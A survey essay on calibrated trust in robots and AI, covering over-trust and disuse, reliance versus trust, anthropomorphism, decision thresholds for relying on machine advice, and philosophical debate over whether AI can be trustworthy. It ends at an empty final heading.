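# Calibrated trust in robots and AI: over-trust, humanlike design and the choice of moral principles

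## What trust in a machine is and when it is calibrated

Trust in machines is people's willingness to depend on robots, AI systems and other automated devices when a failure could harm them. Research on the subject goes back to the 1980s, when computer-based decision aids were spreading and early studies found that users accepted their advice even when it was plainly wrong (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). Other operators, by contrast, ignored control systems that were giving them good information. The machines have since changed from autopilots and alarms to robots and chatbots, but the central problem is still how to get people to trust a machine as much as it deserves and no more.

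Trusting a machine too much or too little can have bad consequences. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse".

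False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the hours when nothing is wrong. It will give about ten false alarms for each real fault. Operators who start to ignore it are responding to its frequent false alarms, and much of the blame lies with whoever set the threshold. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without regard to how well the people left in it will perform. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

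### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is a behavior. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still do the job by hand because there is no time to switch it on. Another may be so overloaded that she uses a controller she doubts.

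*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of gaps between stated trust and behaviour in both directions. Some people say they trust an AI system but do not use it. In one cross-cultural study, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. So a company cannot infer from heavy use of its product that users trust it.

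Reliability is how often a machine does a given task correctly under given conditions. It is one of the qualities that can make a machine deserve trust, which together make up its trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues distinguish a machine's *actual* trustworthiness from its *perceived* trustworthiness, which is how trustworthy people believe it is. Engineers can build a safe and accurate system, but they cannot program people's trust in it, because people judge a machine by whatever cues they have, much as they judge strangers.

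This matters because much work on AI ethics conflates the two. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, examined 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with ethical principles for AI. Of these, 108 linked trust to transparency and explainability, and many assumed that explaining a system would build trust in it. The results were unclear in the papers that had data. An explanation can also be misleading, and might then raise trust that the system does not deserve.

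Duenser and Douglas also point out that trust in a technology can be trust in the device or in the people who supply it. Someone may happily use a navigation app from a company whose values she dislikes. If a researcher asks whether she trusts the app, her answer could be about the app or the company.

### Performance trust and moral trust

People can trust a machine to be competent without trusting it to be honest or well-meaning, or the reverse. For example, an autonomous weapon might outperform soldiers on the battlefield, but people strongly distrust such weapons, largely because they see them as less moral. The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire on this difference, which Everett and colleagues adopt. It measures performance trust (reliability and capability) with items such as "can count on" and "skilled", and moral trust (sincerity and ethicality) with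 items such as "authentic" and "has integrity".

Moral trust in this sense is a fact about the person. It requires only that someone treats the machine as a thing that could be sincere or ethical, and whether the machine really could be is a separate matter. (Some philosophers think that it could not, and that talk of trusting machines is therefore a mistake.)

Many questionnaires do not separate trust in a machine's reliability from trust in its integrity. One widely used scale counts the items "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" toward a single total. If that total rises, a reader cannot tell whether people think the machine has become more accurate or more honest.

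Lee and See had already sorted the grounds of trust in a related way. *Performance* is what the automation does and how well it does it. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers made it and whether people are using it for that. They liken process to a person's integrity and purpose to benevolence. The comparison with benevolence is imperfect, because a designer's purpose can be clear to a user and still be bad.

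Everett and colleagues organise the research under six principles. Three are that people base their trust on cues, that trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour are distinct, and that trust concerns morality as well as performance. The other three are that trust varies with the machine, with the person and with what that person stands to gain.

Trust varies with the machine. In a global survey of 48,340 people, almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff. The basis for trust also differs between machines. In a study of 20 systems, performance was the stronger indicator of trust for Google Maps, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. Trust varies just as widely between people. One review put average trust at about 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia,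 though differences in sampling and in how people use rating scales may explain some of the gap.

Self-interest is the least studied influence on trust. People trust self-driving cars more for others than for themselves, and they trust a car that protects its passengers more than one that protects pedestrians. They are also less likely to call an AI system's unfair decision unjust when they benefit from it. This makes it hard to judge a machine's merits from people's trust in it, since trust can rise or fall while the machine stays the same.

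### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See name three properties of trust that fits a machine well. One is *calibration*, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's capability, and under-trust, which they call distrust, falls short of it.

*Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose three robots do a task correctly 60%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a user expects 78%, 80% and 82%. Her trust in the middle robot is perfectly calibrated. But her trust differs little between the three robots, so she will rely too much on the worst and too little on the best.

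*Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may trust a car to keep its lane but not to spot cyclists. If that trust also has high temporal specificity, it will drop in fog and recover when the fog lifts. Trust with low specificity applies to the car as a whole, averaged over months.

Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say the idea needs more research. They cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

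Definitions of well-fitted trust vary. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found several competing terms, often with more than one definition each. Some papers count how often users end up with the right answer, which measures behaviour. Others compare people's beliefs with the machine's trustworthiness. This is closer to Lee and See's idea and to the definition used here, in which trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's trustworthiness on each task.

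*Warranted* trust must also be caused by the machine's trustworthiness. A shopper who trusts an online shop because of its attractive design may happen to be right about the shop, in which case her trust is appropriate but not warranted. Her being right seems fragile, because she would presumably still trust the shop if it became dishonest but kept its design.

### Why a match on average is not enough

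Comparing how often a machine is right with how often people follow it does not show whether they follow it when it is right. Suppose a machine answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A follows 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. User B follows 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. User C cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and follows four in five of each, which is 64 right and 16 wrong. Users B and C both follow 80 answers, the same number the machine gets right, but B follows more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

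| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 76 (95%) | 18 (90%) | 94 | 78 |
| User B | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 80 | 84 |
| User C | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 68 |

User A clearly over-relies on the machine. User B's reliance rate exactly equals the machine's reliability, yet B still accepts 40% of its errors and rejects 10% of its correct answers. User C's reliance rate also matches exactly, but C doesn't distinguish correct answers from errors at all. A user with an 80% reliance rate could be catching every error or none.

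C's result also shows that anyone who can't at all tell the machine's good answers from its bad ones would do better to follow all of them, and get 80 right, than to follow 80% of them and get 68. So a person's *trust* can be perfectly calibrated (she expects the machine to be right about four times in five) while her *reliance* is total. This assumes that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. If a wrong answer could kill someone and rejecting a right one wastes a minute, the best policy may be to check everything.

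People can follow an AI's advice nearly as often as it is right and still follow it in the wrong cases. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of how people use AI advice, the AI was right on 75% of trials and participants followed it on 69.5%, which looks like slight under-reliance. But they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and accepted about 61% of the incorrect advice. As a result, they acted appropriately, either following correct advice or overriding incorrect advice, on about 64% of trials, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. Changes to the interface altered how often participants followed the advice but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

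Agreeing with a machine does not prove that a user relied on it, since the user may already have held the same opinion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore uses a scheme that records people's decisions before and after the advice. Over-reliance here means switching from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Someone who was wrong from the start and received bad advice that matched her answer is not over-relying in this sense, because the advice did not change her answer.

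### Why people treat machines as if they were human

People's trust in a machine depends not only on how many errors it makes but also on its name, face, voice and manner. In *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, Phillips and de Visser (2026) distinguish humanlike design from anthropomorphism, which researchers often confuse. Humanlike design is a property of the machine, whose builders gave it features that resemble a person's. Anthropomorphism happens in the observer, who attributes feelings, intentions or other human qualities to the machine. Suppose a robot with eyes backs away when someone approaches. One observer may think that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. An engineer who knows why the eyes are there may attribute no human qualities to it.

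The best-known research on such responses is called "computers are social actors". In its founding experiment, from 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues had students work with a computer that tutored them, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer on the same machine, and others on an identical one in another room. Average ratings were 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if people were sparing the computer's feelings. Nass and Byron Reeves concluded that people react socially to computers automatically, without believing that computers are human. They thought that everyone reacts this way and that the reaction is too deeply rooted in human evolution to fade with experience.

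The effect may have faded anyway. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, where the original had ten per condition. The average was 5.7 in both rooms. Heyselaar argues that the effect belongs to new technology and wears off, but also suggests that people now assume computers share data, so they may have been polite in both rooms. Both averages are close to the old "polite" score, which fits the second explanation, though comparing students three decades apart is weak evidence. The replication does undermine the claim that everyone responds socially to every computer at all times.

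It is less clear whether the effect holds for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that it will, because chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than desktop computers did. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) brings together mixed findings from earlier work. People's politeness toward AI declines over a conversation, faster than it does between humans, but they still judge polite systems more trustworthy.

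A broader theory comes from Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, who set out to explain why people anthropomorphise some things, at some times, and not others. They propose three causes:

- **Knowledge of humans.** People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they reason from themselves and from other people when something seems to act. A face or a voice can bring that knowledge to mind.
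- **The wish to understand and predict.** Treating a thing as if it had intentions is a handy way of explaining it. Someone facing an erratic robot may decide that it "wants" to get past.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack social connection are more likely to find a companion in something that isn't human.

Designers directly control only the machine's cues, and people may interpret the same cues differently. A companion robot may seem like a friend to its lonely owner and an appliance to her visiting son. Trust in an artificial agent that the agent's design helps to produce can be called "synthetic trust", although the literature has no settled definition of the term. Such trust is not always misplaced. An accurate display of a system's confidence can help to produce it, but so can a warm voice on a system that is usually wrong.

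People disagree about what, if anything, besides a machine's reliability should determine how much we trust it. One view is that designers should match trust to measured reliability alone, since a warm voice is no evidence of a low error rate. Some philosophers reply that reliability can justify relying on a machine but never trusting it. Others believe that a humanlike machine could earn a social kind of trust by how it behaves toward people, or that builders should give machines the qualities that would deserve moral trust. Trust in a machine's performance can at least be checked against its error count, but moral trust has no such check and may really be trust in the company behind the machine.

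## The view that trust should match measured reliability

On this view, which is common among engineers, a designer's duty is to let people know when a machine will work and when it won't. A pilot needs to know how often the autopilot fails in icy conditions, and a radiologist needs to know how many tumours a scanning tool misses. Neither needs to know whether the machine is honest or kind. People can settle disagreements about a machine's reliability by counting its errors, but they can't measure its good intentions that way, so calling it "trustworthy" in a moral sense gives users nothing to act on. It may even do harm, because someone who thinks a machine cares about her may stop checking its work.

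On a strict version of this view, any feature that raises trust without raising reliability is a defect. Not all designers go that far. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 papers. One is to brief users on a system's capabilities and limits before they first use it, which anyone who thinks trust should match reliability would accept. Another is to use social cues such as warmth to make people more willing to work with the system, while guarding against over-trust. The paper cites a study in which warmth made agents more desirable as teammates, but competence better predicted how well the task went. Someone who holds the strict view would take that finding as a reason to leave the warmth out.

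### Over-trust as a mistake about risk

In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age*, Wagner, Borenstein and Howard (2018) treat over-trust as a misjudgement of risk. A person over-trusts a robot if she underestimates how likely it is to fail, how bad a failure would be, or both. For example, parents who send a child alone in a self-driving car may think that crashes are rarer than they are. Or they may know the crash rate but not have considered that the child could get stuck in a hot car.

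They give several causes of over-trust. People credit robots with knowledge they don't have, and assume a robot is doing what its developer intended even when it is malfunctioning. In an evacuation experiment that two of them ran, most participants said they had followed the robot because it seemed to know more than they did, or because they thought nobody would or could have programmed it to mislead them. Humanlike features can also create a false sense of familiarity. People also pay less attention when automation usually works. Tesla tells drivers to stay alert while its autopilot steers, but this is hard because they aren't steering themselves.

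To address these causes, they recommend that designers avoid, at least in some cases, features that encourage people to anthropomorphise a robot. Designers should also let users learn how the robot fails and warn them before it meets a situation it handles badly. For example, a car approaching a left turn might warn its driver that uncertainty is rising and suggest switching off the autopilot. Some robots should also detect whether a user is distracted, impaired or a child. This last proposal is in tension with the advice against humanlike features, since a robot that detects people's moods and responds to them will probably seem more human. Their own example is Pepper, a humanlike robot that its maker says can recognise emotions.

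Wagner, Borenstein and Howard chose the word "trust" deliberately, because people behave towards robots much as they do towards other people. The three researchers don't argue that moral language is useless, but their definition of over-trust depends on only two quantities, the chance of failure and how bad the failure would be. Those are enough to derive a rule for when to rely on a machine.

### When to rely on a machine

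Suppose a person can either follow a machine's answer or ignore it. Following a right answer gains her *b*, following a wrong one loses her *c*, and ignoring the machine yields zero. If the chance that the machine is right is *p*, following it is worth on average

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*.

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*), so that fraction is the threshold for relying on the machine. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.5. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 9, the threshold is 0.9. A machine that is right 95% of the time is then worth following, with an average gain of 0.5 per use, while one that is right 80% of the time loses an average of 1 per use.

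One kind of over-trust is overestimating *p*, as when someone thinks an 85% reliable machine is 95% reliable. The other is underestimating the loss from a mistake. Someone who knows the 85% figure but thinks a mistake loses her 4, when it really loses her 9, will use a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.9. She will follow the machine and lose an average of 0.5 each time, while believing she is gaining.

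AI developers have begun to apply the same rule to a model's decision about whether to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose that tests of language models state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, as in the example above, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure would score badly.

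Under this rule, a decision is sound if the odds favoured it at the time, even if it turns out badly. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) defends this standard with the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure and defers to the AI, she has acted sensibly even if this is the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a more demanding standard, under which users must tell good advice from bad, and someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it. That seems too harsh on a user who has no way to tell good advice from bad, though it is a fair criticism of a design that leaves her unable to.

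A person usually has her own answer too. If it has a chance *q* of being right, and the stakes are the same whichever answer she acts on, she should follow the machine whenever *p* is greater than *q*, however large the stakes are. If she can also decline to act, and would then gain and lose nothing, she should follow the machine only when *p* is greater than both *q* and the threshold.

These must be the chances in the case at hand, since overall averages can mislead. Suppose the machine is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, the person is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 44% of the questions, and the machine will be right in about 73% of those disagreements. If she has to answer and knows nothing more about the case, she should side with the machine. But if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, and she can pass the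 question to someone else, she should pass it on even when she and the machine agree, because their shared answer is right only about 86% of the time.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, extend this comparison, measuring reliance only where person and machine disagree. Their baseline is the score of the better of the two working alone. Their upper limit is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the details of each case, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. People can fall short of this limit by following the machine too often or too seldom (reliance loss), or by following it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss). The two losses need different fixes, because telling people the machine's accuracy may help if they have the wrong idea of it, but someone who knows the figure and still picks the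 wrong cases needs better information about each case, or more reason to look at it.

### Dorsch and Deroy's case for communicating reliability

In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, the philosophers John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2024) defend the stronger claim that machines do not need to be morally trustworthy. They also think today's AI cannot be morally trustworthy, because it cannot do the right thing for the right reasons, but their main argument does not depend on this.

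One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania introduced in 2016. When someone phones a hotline to report that a child may be at risk, the tool combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score, which a call screener uses to help decide whether to open an investigation. A wrong score could expose a child to abuse or a family to a needless investigation, so the screener needs to know when to rely on it.

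Dorsch and Deroy ask whether a moral machine would help the screener. If a perfectly moral human replaced the tool, the screener could not tell from that person's goodness whether a given score was accurate. Predicting maltreatment takes knowledge of what leads to it, and an amoral expert could have that knowledge. Giving the tool emotions would not help either. If the screener learned that a score of 15 out of 20 came from fear rather than sadness, she would still have to find out what the fear was about. An explanation of the score would help her, but a machine can provide one without being moral.

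They do think moral trust is useful between people. You might let your partner cut your hair even though they have never cut anyone's, because you know they will be careful and considerate of your feelings. You rely on their character because they have no track record. A system trained and tested on cases with known answers already has a track record, so on this argument we don't need to rely on its character.

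Dorsch and Deroy argue that the screener instead needs a second score, showing how confident the tool is in the first. A score of 18 out of 20 calls for a different response if the tool is 80% confident in it than if it is 20% confident. The tool could also show the main reason, such as a parent's recent drug charges, and that its confidence would fall to 20% without them. Dorsch and Deroy also propose using "reliable" instead of "trustworthy" in public language whenever the meaning would be the same.

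The argument against moral machines is persuasive within its limits, but the proposed scores have problems. Dorsch and Deroy offer the F1 score as a measure of reliability and treat it as another name for a model's confidence. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are real (precision) with the share of real cases that the model flags (recall). Because it is one figure for a whole test set, it would be the same for every call, and a screener could not use it to tell which calls the model had scored accurately. Dorsch and Deroy also mention that the tool's statistical method gives a probability for each case, which is a more defensible measure of confidence.

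Another difficulty is that a risk score is already a probability, so the second score is a probability about a probability. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024) explains in *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty* why such figures are hard to verify. Someone who acts only on well-calibrated predictions can do no better than to treat them as the true probabilities. But there is no ground truth against which to check a model's uncertainty about its own probabilities, and no scoring method can reward it for reporting that uncertainty faithfully. Researchers commenting on her post point to exceptions, such as problems where several people can label the same case independently, but a family's future happens only once. A cruder warning, such as one that a family's records are incomplete, would be easier to check.

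Dorsch and Deroy later tested whether moral language makes a practical difference. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged AI systems in cars. The label did not significantly affect how much they blamed the AI in three scenarios, how confident they felt about using it, or whether they intended to use it. Those who read about "trustworthy" AI were more likely to agree that such systems care about our well-being, perhaps because they had read that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. They also expected the technology to be easier to learn, but that result only just reached significance, and with eight questions tested it could well be chance. The experiment suggests that developers would lose little by dropping the word "trustworthy".

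### Which reliability?

Reliability varies with the task and the conditions, and a software update can make earlier error counts obsolete. General-purpose language models are an extreme case. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model correctly answered about 95% of a set of school mathematics problems but only 8% of a set of hard factual questions. An average over both sets would understate the model's reliability on the mathematics and overstate it on the factual questions. Stronger models will do better, but their reliability will still vary by task.

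Developers can measure reliability more finely by publishing a separate rate for each task and set of conditions, and by testing again after every update. They can also make errors more predictable. Zhu and colleagues put consistency ahead of accuracy because users can learn to work around systematic errors but not random ones. Dorsch and Deroy likewise define reliability as consistent competence, including in new situations. Screeners in Allegheny County came to think their tool was unreliable after they reran it on what looked like the same information and the score changed, apparently at random.

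Some tasks have no track record. Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to systems trained on cases with known answers, and say that using AI on novel tasks without the right training would be unethical and bad engineering. This rule is sensible for child welfare but helps little with chatbots, which people routinely use for tasks that nobody has scored. Critics add that even in familiar tasks, new cases differ slightly from the test data, and that somebody has to choose which scores to publish. Someone who holds the view can accept this and reply that users must then trust the people who choose the scores, which is different from trusting the machine.

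Philosophers also disagree about whether a track record can justify trusting a system when nobody can explain how it works. According to Robertson (2025) in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Baron thinks a sound inductive basis is enough, while Fan thinks the system's opacity rules trust out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. An explanation presumably matters most when conditions have changed, because past successes are then a weaker guide.

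It may be better for general-purpose models to judge each question as it comes. He and colleagues trained models to take a target probability from the user, such as 0.9, and to answer only if they are at least that likely to be right. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

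Their larger model came much closer when all the questions were pooled, with accuracy only 0.1 percentage points below the target on average. On the hard factual questions, however, the average shortfall was 37 points out of a possible 45. A user who saw only the pooled figure would think the model almost perfectly calibrated and would be badly misled if she asked it about obscure facts.

Accurate information may also fail to change what people do. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system improved users' estimates of its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Later trials of confidence displays have had mixed results. Saying that a designer who has informed people has done her duty is a weak defence of the view if the aim was to prevent accidents.

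### Who sets the costs?

Error counts can supply *p* in the rule, but not *b* and *c*. In child welfare, suppose that missing a child in danger is *m* times as bad as investigating a family needlessly. Data on the tool's accuracy can't show what *m* should be, however much we collect. By the same reasoning as before, the rule is to investigate whenever the risk is above 1/(1 + *m*). The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if missing a child is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

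Choosing what to measure also involves value judgements. A county that compared two tools by F1 score would see no difference between them if both scored 0.72, even if they made different kinds of errors. One might be right about 90% of the families it flags but miss 40% of the children at risk, while the other finds 90% of those children but 40% of its flags are false.

Measuring reliability also requires choosing what counts as a right answer. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will later be involved with a family, not whether a child will come to harm. If officials watch some families more closely than others, the tool could predict involvement accurately and still be unfair to those families. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study which found that decisions based on the tool's predictions were racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias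 by overriding the predictions. Workers also have information that the tool lacks, such as whether parents in a custody battle keep reporting each other. In those cases their *q* may well be higher than the machine's *p*.

Supporters of the view have a good reply to part of this objection, which is that engineers can estimate *p* and leave judgements about how bad each mistake would be to whoever has the right to make them. The system designed by He and colleagues works this way because, they argue, a fixed penalty for errors represents only one attitude to risk. The objection also doesn't show that machines should be moral, since people can make these judgements themselves. Supporters can therefore still claim that moral language adds nothing to an estimate of reliability. But they have to give up the broader claim that such language adds nothing useful, because people can't apply the rule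 until they have decided how bad each mistake would be.

Letting the user decide how much each kind of mistake matters works best when she will bear the consequences. A call screener's mistakes mostly affect other people, and she doesn't set the policy. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes guidelines that strongly encourage investigating the highest-scoring cases, so the county had already made part of the judgement for her. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), the county said it had sought the community's views, including at six meetings about the project. The outside parties named in its evaluation were mostly agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations, along with a family court judge. At the community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, which is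 a different question from how many needless investigations would be justified to protect one more child.

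## The view that machines can be relied on but not trusted

Many philosophers agree with the engineers that users need to know how reliable a machine is. But they think reliability can justify relying on a machine, not trusting it, because trust is something people have in other people. On this view, a driver who says she trusts her autopilot is either speaking loosely or mistaken about what kind of thing an autopilot is. These philosophers also worry that people who think of a machine as trustworthy may hold it, rather than its makers, responsible for its failures.

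### Disappointment and betrayal

The argument starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 distinction between reliance and trust. People are disappointed when something they rely on fails, but they may feel betrayed when someone they trust fails them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, gives the examples of a computer that won't turn on, a broken lift and a dog that tears up the couch while its owner is at work. These are annoying, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by them.

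People can also rely on a person without trusting him. Ryan borrows a case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If the women know this, they can rely on him as long as the sanctions last. He could disappoint them but not betray them, since they never thought he had a better motive.

Philosophers disagree about what turns reliance into trust. Baier thought it was the other person's goodwill. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person should be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Katherine Hawley instead proposed that trusting someone to do something means believing she has committed herself to doing it and relying on her to follow through. Commitment fits some cases better than goodwill does, since you can trust a plumber who has taken the job even if he dislikes you.

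Machines seem to have neither goodwill nor commitments of their own. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the resulting argument, which they go on to reject:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations toward the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have none of these.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

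By the same reasoning, machines cannot be untrustworthy either. A con man can be untrustworthy because he is capable of good motives. Calling a machine untrustworthy would be a category mistake, like giving a number a colour. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".

If that is right, any amount of moral trust in a machine is a mistake. Performance trust can still be appropriate, though these philosophers would call it reliance.

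### Ryan's three accounts of trust

Ryan tests AI against three accounts of trust. In all three, a person who trusts another party is confident that it will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it does not. AI can meet these conditions, for example when a passenger gets into a self-driving car. The accounts differ on motives and betrayal.

| Account | Why the other party is expected to act | Is betrayal possible? | Ryan's verdict on AI |
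|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Any reason will do, if the prediction is sound | Not part of the account | Qualifies, but this is only reliance |
| Affective | Goodwill toward the person who trusts | Yes | Fails, because it feels nothing |
| Normative | A commitment to do what it ought to do | Yes | Fails, because it cannot bear responsibility |

AI meets the conditions of the rational account, so Ryan has to show that the account does not describe trust. One of his reasons is that it would count the sexist employer as someone his staff trust. But a defender of the account could agree that they trust him to behave at work. Zanotti and colleagues see little hope of settling such disputes, because philosophers who disagree about what trust is also disagree about which relationships are examples of it. Ryan's other reason, which he takes from Onora O'Neill, is that trust can go beyond the evidence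 of past behaviour, as when former enemies sign a peace treaty. This is a better reason, although the signatories may also be predicting what the other side now has an interest in doing.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective test because nothing matters to it. Engineers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but the system does not care whether it lets anyone down. Ryan's paper is about "narrow" AI, built for specific tasks. Today's general-purpose models can do far more, but greater ability alone does not answer an objection about feelings.

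The normative test requires someone who can understand what others expect of her, decide whether she ought to do it, and take the blame if she fails. If a friend asks her to keep secret that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, she should tell the police, and being able to see that is part of what makes her trustworthy. Ryan contrasts this with Herman Tavani's story of a robot chauffeur that will not run a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but says it would be unfair to call this a betrayal, because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

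### Who answers for the machine

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Ryan replies that when such a machine causes harm, someone still has to answer for it, and that companies already have a duty to make sure their products are safe. If car makers could blame a crash on the car's own decisions, they could release cars sooner and test them less.

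The moral principle behind the view is that responsibility must stay with the people who make, sell and use machines rather than pass to the machines. This principle does not depend on the argument about the meaning of "trust", because someone could think a machine is trustworthy and still want its maker to pay for the damage it does.

In *AI & Global Governance* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody can trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers, and that nobody should need to. The first argument seems too narrow, at least if "peers" means equals, since children trust their parents and patients trust their surgeons. The second is stronger. Companies can record who wrote each piece of code and why, which data they used, and how they tested and monitored the system. Bryson would make them liable for damage unless they can prove that they took such care.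 She points out that societies already hold banks and governments to account, although the brains of the people who run them are much harder to inspect than software.

Bryson also warns against making AI systems legal persons. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose money, liberty or status, and no one knows how to build a machine that would be deterred in the same way. A company could therefore shift its liabilities onto an AI legal person, which would then be "the ultimate shell company".

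She is too optimistic when she says we can know how likely a system is to perform its task, and only that task, since users keep finding new tasks for general-purpose models. But liability does not require that knowledge. Records can show who released a model and what tests they ran, even if they cannot show why it gave a particular answer.

Moving trust from the machine to the company raises a problem. As with Potter's employer, people can rely on a company that makes safe products to avoid paying damages, but by Ryan's standard they should not trust it. Bryson can accept this, since she wants to make trust unnecessary. Ryan would find it harder to accept, because he wants organisations to be trustworthy and liability law cannot give a company goodwill, even if it makes the company careful.

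Still, talk of trusting technology often refers to trust in people. Ryan says that eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company, or the people in it, to deal with fraud. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, a study of a decision-support tool for childbirth, also takes the phrase to refer indirectly to the people and processes behind a technology. This reading fits a patient who trusts a hospital's software because she trusts the hospital, but not someone who confides in a companion robot and has never thought about its manufacturer.

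### Trust without trustworthiness

*Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) focuses mainly on the owners of companion robots. It accepts that people can come to feel something like the trust they have in one another, but argues that social robots seem to lack the properties that would make them either trustworthy or untrustworthy. The paper concludes that people should not trust social robots, at least for now, because the robots could harm them and it might be unclear who should put the harm right.

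This version of the argument is more useful to designers than the claim about a category mistake, because it does not depend on how people use the word "trust" and it identifies a risk in making a robot seem to care. Some philosophers reply that a robot can earn a kind of trust by appearing social. Ryan calls such trust misplaced, and thinks it could deceive people about what the machine can do and obscure the responsibility of the company that made it.

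Critics also see the label "trustworthy AI" as a form of ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to look responsible without taking on the obligations. Metzinger belonged to the expert group that wrote the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, yet he attacked the guidelines in a newspaper article, "Ethics washing made in Europe". *AI vs "AI"*, an essay in the magazine *Technology and Society*, criticizes companies for marketing AI as trustworthy while also claiming that it is beyond its creators' control once it leaves the shop floor. If people accept both claims, a company benefits from their trust and avoids the blame when things go wrong.

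Ryan proposes saying "reliable AI" instead. That would help a little, since a customer who reads that a product is reliable can ask for its error rate. But a company could advertise reliable AI without publishing any figures, so the new label could be as uninformative as the old one. It also may not catch on. Freiman (2023), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, shares the worry about responsibility but expects people to keep using the old term.

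### A separate notion of trust for AI

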